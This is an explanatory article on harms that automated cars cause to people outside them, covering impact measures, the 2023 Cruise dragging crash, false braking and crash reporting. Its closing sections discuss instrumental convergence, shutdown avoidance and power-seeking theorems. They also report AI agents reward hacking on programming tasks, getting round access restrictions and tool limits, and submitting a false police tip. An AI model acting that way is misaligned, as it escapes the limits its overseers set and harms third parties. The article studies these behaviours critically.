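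The measure can also miss harm that several vehicles cause together. If two cars close in on a third from both sides, each may score zero, because the driver between them would still be trapped if just one of them had made its expected move. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) solves this in a gridworld by scoring groups as well as individuals. A company that runs many automated cars in one city would need group scoring, since its cars could box somebody in without any single car scoring badly.

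The 2025 version is too slow to run while a car is driving, and the researchers tested it only on simplified simulated vehicles. They suggest using its scores to train a faster system. Developers could already use it offline to search simulated drives for moments when the car left somebody with almost no safe options.

### Asking people which effects matter

A system can learn from people which changes they mind, rather than penalising every change. A method published by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein in 2020 has the system learn a separate penalty for side effects, then keep that penalty as low as it can while staying close to its best performance on the task. For a car, the designer might allow journeys to take 3% longer and have the software use the extra time to reduce side effects on other people.

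Feedback can also correct a reward that designers have already written, which is the aim of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Its tests include simulated pandemic and blood-glucose tasks, but the same approach could start from a driving reward that covers only the car's own collisions. People would compare pairs of drives, and training would adjust the reward where its scores did not match their preferences.

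The main drawback is that feedback is often expensive, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) note in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*. They also note that how fast a system learns depends on how it represents the world. If a car's software doesn't distinguish wet road from dry, feedback can't teach it to slow down for puddles. They propose that people make small changes to the surroundings instead, which for the puddle might mean clearing a drain. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) aims to learn more from each question by matching the form of feedback to the situation, and reports good results in four simulated settings.

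Krakovna and colleagues doubt that a system would learn to avoid side effects in general this way, because that depends on how varied the examples are and how well the system generalises from them. Lindner and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a high impact score prompts a question to the designer. A car can't wait for an answer in an emergency, but its developers can answer thousands of these questions about simulated drives before it goes on the road.

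Saisubramanian and colleagues add that existing work mostly studies how a single system affects its surroundings, and they list settings with several agents as an open problem. This problem includes non-contact crashes, which always involve several agents.

### Counting what other people want

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues object that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation measure only what the system itself will be able to do later. They would have it count the interests of others directly:

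total reward = *α*₁ × own reward + Σ *αᵢ* × expected reward of agent *i*

Each *α* is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much one agent's interests count. In one gridworld test, two robots each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. The first robot, whose own coefficient was 1, learned its behaviour while the other followed a fixed routine.

| Coefficient for the other robot | What the first robot did | First robot's score | Other robot's score |
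|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Let the other robot go first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lost the first robot 1 point and saved the other 90, so it became worthwhile once the coefficient passed 1/90, or about 0.011. Very little concern for others is enough when helping them requires little sacrifice. In the plank example the coefficient had to be much higher, because braking reduced the passengers' safety by nearly as much as it improved everyone else's.

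A large coefficient can also cause harm. In another test, the robot had a coefficient of 10 for an agent who hated people walking through its garden. The robot built a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer route. A car that gave most weight to the driver behind might likewise brake too gently for a pedestrian.

*Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers* (2026) applies a similar idea to route choice. In a simulation of 1,035 vehicles on the road network of Ingolstadt, Germany, rewarding automated cars according to their effect on everyone's travel time shortened journeys for them and for human drivers, compared with selfish routing. But in some cases the automated cars gained less than they would have with selfish routing. The study concerns delay, which is much easier to measure than danger.

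To use this method for evasive manoeuvres, a developer would have to estimate what each nearby person wants and put those wants on one scale. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave both problems open. The driver rewards that Sadigh and colleagues inferred from recordings partly solve the first. A planner could add those rewards to its own score, so that a manoeuvre that relied on making someone brake would score lower.

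### Learning from the way people drive

Recordings of human driving reflect many concerns that nobody wrote down. Drivers slow down beside a child on a scooter, leave a gap for someone waiting to turn and avoid stopping just beyond a bend. A policy trained to copy these drivers can pick up their habits without a reward term for each. Some methods also use driving data to learn who usually makes way. George and colleagues describe one that treats whoever gives up more of their preferred path as acting more responsibly, but they object that it doesn't consider who caused the conflict.

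The same recordings contain speeding, tailgating and inattention, and a policy that copies people learns these too. Developers can remove the worst drives from the data, but only if they recognise what is wrong with them. George and colleagues argue that rules based on current human behaviour may also not suit automated cars, because the cars sense, decide and move differently from people. A car that reacts in a tenth of a second might follow another vehicle closely without hitting it, but still alarm the driver in front.

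Human driving may be most useful as a baseline. SPACeR's reward for human-like driving works much like an impact measure whose default is what an ordinary driver would do. At 30 metres per second, that default is far safer than doing nothing. The reward would also discourage strange manoeuvres, such as drifting towards a neighbouring car to make its driver drop back, even if nobody had listed them.

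This protection is weakest in emergencies. Recordings of human driving contain few emergencies, and the drivers in those may have panicked and swerved. A car that stayed close to human behaviour when a plank fell in front of it might swerve too. Developers therefore still need to set explicit limits on what the car may do to the driver in the next lane.

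## Looking for harm to others on real roads

Robotaxis now carry passengers in several American cities, so investigators can check whether the harms predicted in theory and in simulation also happen in traffic. The right remedy again depends on the cause. The car may have been given a goal that didn't account for everyone's safety. Its fallback action, which it takes after something goes wrong, may not have suited the situation. The software may have misread the road, or another driver may have made a mistake. A serious crash often has more than one of these causes.

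The cases below show cars hurting or obstructing people whom their software had overlooked or misperceived. None shows a deployed car choosing to endanger someone to avoid a collision. The Cruise car's 2022 left turn in San Francisco comes closest, but a wrong prediction about the other car would also explain it.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

In the best-documented case, a human-driven Nissan struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres.

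Cruise (2024) released two reports it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent looked for the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports' timelines and criticised some of their conclusions. The table gives the main events, timed from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian.

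| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 9.7 metres per second without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.6 metres from the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software commands braking and steering |
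| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 8.3 metres per second |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for the last time |

While the pedestrian was crossing its lane, the Cruise car sped up from about 2.5 to 6 metres per second. Its software correctly predicted that she would be out of the lane before the car arrived. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take care and slow down, or otherwise protect the pedestrian. The extra speed also left less time to react to anything unexpected.

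By 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths that the software predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision. But Exponent found that the software checked only whether either of them would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they might hit each other. Software that also checked for collisions between other road users would have had about four seconds to slow the car before she landed in front of it.

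Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided hitting her if it had commanded the brakes when she landed in its lane, but it did so about half a second later. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's crash. That is hard to reconcile with the calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

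Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit her too. People typically take 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only a driver at the quick end of that range would have braked in time. As for the dragging, however, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car pulled over

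After a collision, the Cruise software chose a response based on what the car had hit and where the impact was on the car. The right response to this crash was an emergency stop, after which the car stays where it is. After a less serious collision, such as one the software judged to be on the side, the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

The software detected the collision but put it in the wrong place. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could pick up only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and classed the crash as a side impact.

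A second error then set the car moving again. It was already in the outermost lane and had no need to move, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, and it set off one twentieth of a second after stopping. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and did not identify or track them. The car stopped again only because her body was resisting its movement, which made one wheel turn at a different rate from the others, and the software treated the mismatch as a malfunction. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

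The car was trying to reach what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Pulling over after a scrape along the side of the car is sensible because it protects the drivers behind and clears the road. Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets may have encouraged Cruise to have the car move so quickly.

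The software misjudged where the pedestrian was and followed its fallback goal of pulling over. If it had located her correctly, its own rules would have kept the car still. Nothing in the reports suggests that dragging her was a strategy. It made pulling over harder, and the car would have made the same manoeuvre with nothing underneath. The swerve around the plank, by contrast, could happen even with perfect perception.

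Better perception would therefore have prevented the dragging, but so would a more cautious fallback that made the car wait whenever someone might be underneath it. Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already dragging her. Koopman recommends that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.

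Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and said that the new version would have kept the car stationary. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had already opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars drove carefully enough around pedestrians. NHTSA's closing report, *ODI Resume* (2025), lists 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five were collisions, and three of those injured someone. In all five, the Cruise car had tried to avoid the pedestrian. Because Cruise had stopped operating, NHTSA closed the investigation without ruling on the cars' general behaviour around pedestrians.

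### Braking for things that are not there

An automated car can also endanger the driver behind it by braking hard for an obstacle that doesn't exist. Both ordinary cars with driver assistance and robotaxis have done this. In October 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a software update could set off false emergency braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 newer Teslas after 354 complaints of sudden braking with driver assistance switched on. At the time, NHTSA knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

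The robotaxi company Cruise recalled 1,194 cars in August 2024 to resolve an NHTSA investigation into hard braking. NHTSA also investigated Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its test cars braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox recalled the software on 258 cars in 2025.

The Zoox crashes show that such a collision can harm one party much more than the other. Suppose a motorcycle weighing 300 kg with its rider runs into a 2,000 kg car while travelling 5 metres per second faster than the car. By Geisslinger and colleagues' formula, the motorcycle's velocity changes by 4.3 metres per second and the car's by less than 0.7. The rider may also fall into traffic. The crash would barely affect a score based on injuries to the car's own passengers.

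False braking usually begins with an error of perception, but the car's goal affects how often an error turns into an emergency stop. The software is rarely certain that an obstacle is real. Write *p* for the probability that it is, and *H* for the harm of hitting it. Write *q* for the probability that hard braking leads the vehicle behind to hit the car, and *R* for the harm of that crash. If braking would prevent the collision ahead, it reduces the total expected harm when

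*p* × *H* > *q* × *R*

If the following vehicle has a 10% chance of hitting the car, and that crash would be 30% as harmful as the one ahead, the car should brake hard when *p* is above 3%. If the developers leave the following driver out of the calculation, *R* is zero, and any chance of an obstacle, however small, justifies an emergency stop. These figures are invented, but the choice between hard and moderate braking in the earlier table involves the same trade-off.

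Developers can also make a car too reluctant to brake. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was programmed to delay hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, partly because of concern about false alarms. Developers therefore can't protect the driver behind simply by making the car slower to brake. They need better perception and software that accounts for how close the vehicle behind is.

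### Whether other drivers hit automated cars more often

Rear-end crashes have been common in reports about automated cars from the beginning. In *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (2017), Favarò and colleagues studied 26 crashes and found that about 62% were rear-end collisions, roughly twice the usual share for American traffic. In most of these, a human driver had hit the automated car from behind.

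A high share of rear-end crashes doesn't prove that automated cars brake badly. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in one of them. If an automated car has only two, and is also hit from behind in one, the share doubles from 25% to 50%. The rate of rear-end crashes is the same, but the car has fewer crashes of other kinds. Automated cars also spend much of their time in city traffic, where people often bump into the car ahead. A fair comparison would use rates per mile on similar streets and include the minor collisions that human drivers seldom report.

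Even a high rate would not establish the cause, because the following driver may have been inattentive. The Machine Record, a public register of incidents involving robots, reproduces Waymo's account of a crash in Las Vegas in July 2026. A Waymo car was slowing for a stop sign with its right indicator on. An SUV behind it moved right, clipped the back of the Waymo car, hit a utility pole and bounced back into the Waymo car. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

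From this account, the SUV's driver seems to have made the mistake. But Waymo supplied the account and didn't include how hard its car was braking, which an investigator would need to know before ruling out that the car contributed to the crash. If the SUV had passed a few centimetres further to the right, it could have hit the pole without touching the Waymo car. The injuries might have been the same, but the crash would have been much less likely to appear in the records.

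### Stopping in the way

A stationary robotaxi may avoid causing a collision and still do harm. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said that self-driving car companies had to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that driverless cars had been entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, and that the regulator wanted to see solutions by the end of the month. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the US Department of Transportation as saying that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public".

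Koopman notes that Cruise's cars had caused tension with San Francisco well before the October 2023 crash by blocking streets and interfering with emergency crews. In August 2023, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, injuring the robotaxi's passenger, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to scale back its operations.

A blocked ambulance is the harm on real roads that most resembles a side effect in the strict sense, because a score that covers only collisions leaves out the harm to a patient who reaches hospital ten minutes late. However, some of these cars may have failed to recognise the emergency, which would be a fault of perception. Investigators would have to check each car's recordings to see whether it had identified the ambulance before it stopped.

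A fallback that works well for one car can also work badly when a whole fleet uses it at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm it was safe to go. So many cars asked at once that the replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A test with a single car would probably not have revealed the problem.

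Trying to get out of the way can also be risky. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* describes a video from Austin in August 2026. A Tesla robotaxi turned into a corner that the city had closed off with bollards to protect pedestrians, waited several seconds, and then hit two of the bollards as it squeezed out between them. The video doesn't show whether the software failed to detect the bollards, which would be a perception error, or treated hitting them as acceptable, which would mean it gave too little weight to what the car might damage.

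A car programmed to clear the road quickly can drag someone who is underneath it, as in the Cruise crash, but one programmed to stay still can hold up an ambulance. Designers can make the car's response depend on why it stopped. After any collision, it should wait for a person to check the scene. If it stopped only because it could not determine how to proceed, and an ambulance is approaching, it should move as soon as it detects a clear path.

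### What crash rates say about people outside the car

Individual cases can't show whether robotaxis make the roads more or less dangerous overall, so researchers compare crash rates. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo, studied driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They estimated how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities.

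| Type of crash causing an injury | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| With a pedestrian | 92% |
| With a cyclist | 82% |
| With a motorcyclist | 82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 96% |

Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death were 85% less frequent for Waymo cars than for human drivers. The researchers sorted crashes into 11 types, including front-to-rear collisions, and the Waymo cars did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of them.

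The results for pedestrians and cyclists are good evidence that a car that avoids its own collisions usually protects the people around it. If Waymo's cars kept their passengers safe by hitting people outside, these figures would be much worse.

The study has several weaknesses. Waymo's own staff carried it out. The human crash rates come from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate how many were missing. The distance driven is also too short to show much about deaths. There are about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the US, which works out to about 0.7 over the study's 56.7 million miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would therefore have about an even chance of recording none.

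Insurance claims provide a partial check. In a 2024 study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers would have had. Waymo's staff took part in this study too, but the study doesn't rely on the same crash records. Claims can also include non-contact crashes, because a driver who hit a barrier while avoiding a robotaxi can claim against its operator, provided the driver knows which car was involved and can show that it contributed.

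Unrecorded non-contact crashes would have to be very common to cancel out reductions of this size. Suppose human drivers have 100 recorded injury crashes over some distance and robotaxis have 20. Robotaxis would have to cause another 80 that went unrecorded, four for every recorded one, to be as dangerous as human drivers. The number would have to be even higher because human drivers also cause unrecorded non-contact crashes.

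So robotaxis' safety record is unlikely to depend mainly on shifting crashes onto other people, but the rates can't rule out a smaller amount of shifting. A fleet could cut injuries to pedestrians by 92% and still swerve too readily into the next lane when something falls off a lorry, because such emergencies are too rare to affect the total much.

### What companies have to report

The current US reporting rules cover non-contact crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a car counts as involved in a crash if it hits something, or if it "contributes or is alleged to contribute" to another vehicle's impact through its steering, braking or acceleration. The order took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

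In the plank example, the neighbour's crash into the barrier would therefore count. If it killed someone, sent anyone to hospital, set off an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow, the robotaxi company would have to report it within five days. The damaged vehicle need not be the robotaxi. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report. A crash counts only if the automated system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before it.

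The definition still excludes some kinds of harm because it requires a physical impact between a vehicle and a person, another vehicle or property. A cyclist who swerves away from a robotaxi and falls without touching a vehicle doesn't seem to qualify, and neither does a driver who brakes just in time or a patient in a blocked ambulance. A crash in which the company's car touches nothing also goes unreported if it causes no injury and less than $1,000 of damage, although the company must report similar damage if its own car hits something.

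The larger gap is that a company only has to report a crash once it has *notice* of one, meaning information from any source, such as the car's data, a news story or a legal claim. A robotaxi usually registers the jolt when it bumps into something, but it may register nothing unusual when it cuts in front of someone and drives on, even if the other driver hits a barrier a few seconds later. Unless a witness, the police or the injured driver connects the crash with the robotaxi, the company may never learn of it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to update a report when they receive new information, but not to look for more.

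The 2025 order requires less reporting for ordinary cars with driver assistance. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* objects that a company no longer has to report a crash whose only serious result is that the car needed a tow. If one of these cars brakes for no reason and the driver behind hits and wrecks it, the crash can go unreported as long as no air bag goes off and no one goes to hospital. Manufacturers may not learn of such a crash anyway, because private owners drive most of these cars and many of the cars send back little data.

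### How far to trust the reports

A company can also leave the most important part of what it knows out of its reports. By the morning after the October 2023 crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but the company's first two written reports to NHTSA didn't mention it. Cruise first described the dragging in a report filed in November, according to its consent order with NHTSA.

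Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence didn't establish an intention to mislead them. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It also paid NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

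Cruise's managers had concentrated on telling journalists and officials that the Nissan caused the crash. The Nissan did cause the first impact, and the police considered its driver the most at fault. But a company that looks mainly for somebody else to blame is likely to overlook its own car's part in a crash. This is even more likely in non-contact crashes, where there is always another driver who lost control.

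NHTSA's data has further limits. Companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, so researchers can't calculate crash rates from the counts. One company may report more crashes than another because it has a bigger fleet. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, and often only that description would show that the robotaxi had swerved or stopped first.

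### Finding the crashes that nobody reports

Researchers could avoid relying on companies by comparing all the crashes in an area before and after robotaxis arrive. The total would include non-contact crashes even if nobody had linked them to a robotaxi. But in a city area with 1,000 crashes a year, the number typically varies by about 30 from year to year through chance alone. If robotaxis provoked ten extra crashes, the increase would be too small to distinguish from that variation. The method could detect a large effect from a large fleet, but it can't show that a small fleet is harmless.

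The companies' own recordings are a better place to look. Robotaxis have cameras and other sensors facing in every direction. Software could search the 20 seconds or so after each swerve, hard stop or sudden lane change by a robotaxi for another vehicle that braked hard, left its lane or hit something. Engineers could then apply the replay test described earlier. The recordings would miss a crash that happened out of sight, such as one just beyond a bend, so engineers would still need to match them with police and insurance records.

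Counting near misses would give an earlier warning. If drivers behind one company's self-driving cars have to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared twice as often as drivers behind ordinary cars on the same streets, engineers can act before anyone is hurt. They could count near misses in emergencies separately, because that is when a car can most reduce its own risk by shifting it to someone else.

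US regulators could make such measurements standard. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rulemaking on how to assess automated driving, including metrics "to predict and to track safety outcomes". Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the government is also developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. If the metrics cover only collisions that involve the automated car, companies will have a reason to improve that number alone. To encourage companies to protect everyone else too, regulators could also track hard braking by following drivers, delays to emergency vehicles and crashes soon after an evasive manoeuvre.

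## Whether more capable AI systems would choose more harmful means

A robotaxi can only steer, accelerate and brake, so when it blocks an ambulance, it does its damage within a few metres. Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long argued that a more capable system with an equally incomplete goal would do much more damage. It could find strategies that a car's planner would miss and carry out ones that a car can't. Philosophers dispute parts of this argument. Since 2025, there has been some evidence from AI agents that use websites and write software.

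### Means that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a sufficiently capable system would have reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever goal its designers gave it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that some means help with so many different goals that a wide range of intelligent systems would probably pursue them. These means include staying operational, gaining resources, and removing obstacles, which are sometimes people.

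Russell's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stop people from doing that, even if it has no fear of death.

The argument depends on whether a system must prevent only its own collisions or other vehicles' too. A car that is penalised only for hitting something has no reason to stay switched on, because it would score just as well switched off. It has a reason if its developers also reward it for progress towards its destination. A system that must minimise collisions across a whole city has a stronger reason, because it can't prevent any once it is off. Controlling the traffic lights would help it, as would the power to overrule officials who wanted to reopen a road, but its most reliable strategy would be to prevent traffic altogether.

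Suppose this system loses 1 point per crash, in a city with 100 million trips and 1,000 crashes a year. If nothing else affects the score, closing every road raises the yearly total from −1,000 to zero. If each trip also earns 0.0001 points, normal traffic scores 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, so closing every road no longer gives the highest score. The system would still close any road on which more than one trip in 10,000 ended in a crash, even if that road was the only way to reach a hospital.

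Russell's proposed remedy is to leave the system uncertain about what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which Russell wrote with Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, works through a simple case. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the robot off, the bad outcome never happens, and the average rises to 6. The robot therefore does better by not disabling the switch.

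That advantage disappears if the robot is certain about the plan, and it shrinks if the owner often misjudges. A car also can't wait for an answer when a plank falls in front of it, but a system that manages a city's traffic could usually wait before closing a road.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The case for instrumental convergence was informal until *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it for worlds with a finite number of states. The paper examines what the best possible policy would do under different reward functions.

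Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to a switch that turns it off permanently, and the other leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay permanently. The robot is built to maximize its average reward over the long run, so only where it ends up matters. Four different rewards, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the four endings in 24 ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them, so the best policy avoids the switch in the other 18, or three-quarters of the cases. With 99 rooms, it would avoid the switch in 99% of cases.

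The theorem extends this kind of counting to more complicated worlds. Suppose one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, plus something extra. When the rewards are shuffled among the states, the best policy ends up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller one. Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an example. When a ghost catches the player, the game stays on one final screen, but a surviving player can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

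They define a state's *power* as how well a system could do from there, on average, across many possible goals:

power(*s*) = (1 − *γ*)/*γ* × average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the system could get starting there. The *discount rate* *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the system can no longer change, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the system can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average.

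The proof assumes that the policy is exactly optimal, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is rarely true even of learned policies that outperform people. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), relaxes this assumption by extending a result about power to slightly suboptimal policies. The proof also assumes that the system can observe the full state of the world. The result about shutdown applies to systems that maximise average reward over an unlimited future.

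"Most" also counts every way of shuffling the rewards, including many that no designer would write. Turner and colleagues use the same reasoning to suggest that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, because breaking it removes options. This is consistent with Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that breaks a vase to move a box sooner. That robot's reward gives an intact vase no value, while many of the shuffled reward functions give it some.

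### Whether the theorem supports the fear

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that results like these show less than people have claimed. Gallow imagines an intelligent system with randomly chosen desires and uses decision theory to work out what it would tend to do. It would favour choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later. But Gallow finds no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. A system with random desires about every detail of the world could just as easily want to leave a pile of steel where it is as to use it. Gallow concludes that the tendencies the system does have at best weakly support the prediction that it would cause a catastrophe.

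David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), argues that the leading theorems about power-seeking fall well short of establishing that AI systems are likely to disempower humanity. A robot that avoids its off switch has more power in the theorems' mathematical sense, but it may have taken nothing from anyone. Turner and colleagues themselves say they don't yet formally understand when or why policies that seek power would disempower others.

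The best reply is that designers don't choose goals at random. Companies want systems that earn money, win customers or prevent crashes throughout a city, and resources help with all of these. The goals people set may therefore favour acquiring resources more than random goals would. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what developers are likely to build, which the theorem doesn't prove.

A system can also harm somebody without threatening humanity. Gallow finds a tendency to keep more choices open, and in traffic, keeping one driver's choices open often leaves another with fewer. For example, a car that drifts towards its neighbour to make room for itself leaves the neighbour with less room. The objections therefore weaken the case for expecting a global catastrophe much more than the case for examining how a car affects the driver beside it.

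### Whether an intelligent system would know better

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker rejects the idea of a brilliant system that pursues one goal to absurd lengths. He argues that intelligence consists of the ability to choose actions that best satisfy conflicting goals, so engineers could not build an intelligent system and forget to include that ability. To take over a city's traffic, a system would need to understand laws, budgets and the people who run the city, and it would almost certainly also understand that people use roads to travel. Pinker also points out that engineers develop technology gradually, design it to meet many requirements and test it before relying on it. They would have many chances to notice a system that kept closing roads.

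The standard reply is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. A system might predict exactly how angry people would be about a closed road and use the prediction only to plan around their protests. Intelligence helps a system balance its goals, but somebody still has to make other people's interests one of them.

Language models offer a partial test of Pinker's argument, because they have learned a great deal about what people want. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 found justifications for fixing prices in a simulated business, although it had previously described price-fixing as unethical. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, reports that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by exploiting flaws in the scoring. METR asked o3 ten times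 whether behaviour like this matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. In both cases the model had the knowledge that Pinker's argument relies on and still acted against it.

Pinker's argument about engineering is stronger. No company would sell a car rewarded only for avoiding collisions, and in the city example, one extra term was enough to rule out closing every road. But testing before release can fail. Anthropic says its own tests gave no warning of the most serious misbehaviour it later found in its models.

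### Whether a car could do any of this

Engineers answer more simply that a car can't do most of these things. Its planner can't choose to bribe an official, however extensively it searches, because bribery isn't among its options. This protection doesn't depend on giving the car the right goal.

The reply is convincing for the most ambitious strategies on the list ordered by foresight. A narrow range of actions also limits how many people one car can hurt, but the car could still swerve into the next lane and hurt someone.

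Developers can also widen the range of actions available to a system. A robotaxi company needs software to decide where its cars go, and that software can affect a whole city for months. If the company rewarded it only for reducing collisions per week, the software could succeed by refusing trips to neighbourhoods with many cyclists or difficult junctions, and residents there would lose the service. The software wouldn't need great intelligence to find this strategy, because it would only have to identify which trips had ended in crashes.

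### Harm done by AI agents

AI agents can take a much wider range of actions than a car. They are language models that can use tools, such as a web browser, to carry out tasks with many steps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unwanted action by the company's Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

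On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia site that collects tips for the police about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Its task was to invent example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages, which included this site. The model indicated on the form that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective spent time on it. The police found out only when Anthropic told them in October.

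The false tip looks like a side effect, because submitting the form completed the example task and misleading a murder investigation did nothing to help complete it. A person with the same instructions would probably have stopped on reading the words "unsolved murder". But the instructions were also careless, because they let a model try things out on real websites that it hadn't chosen.

Getting around a fee is closer to an instrumental strategy, since the model needed the data for its task. Fortune quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the cases involved "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The self-play policy from Tartu similarly drove around the line that marked a red light.

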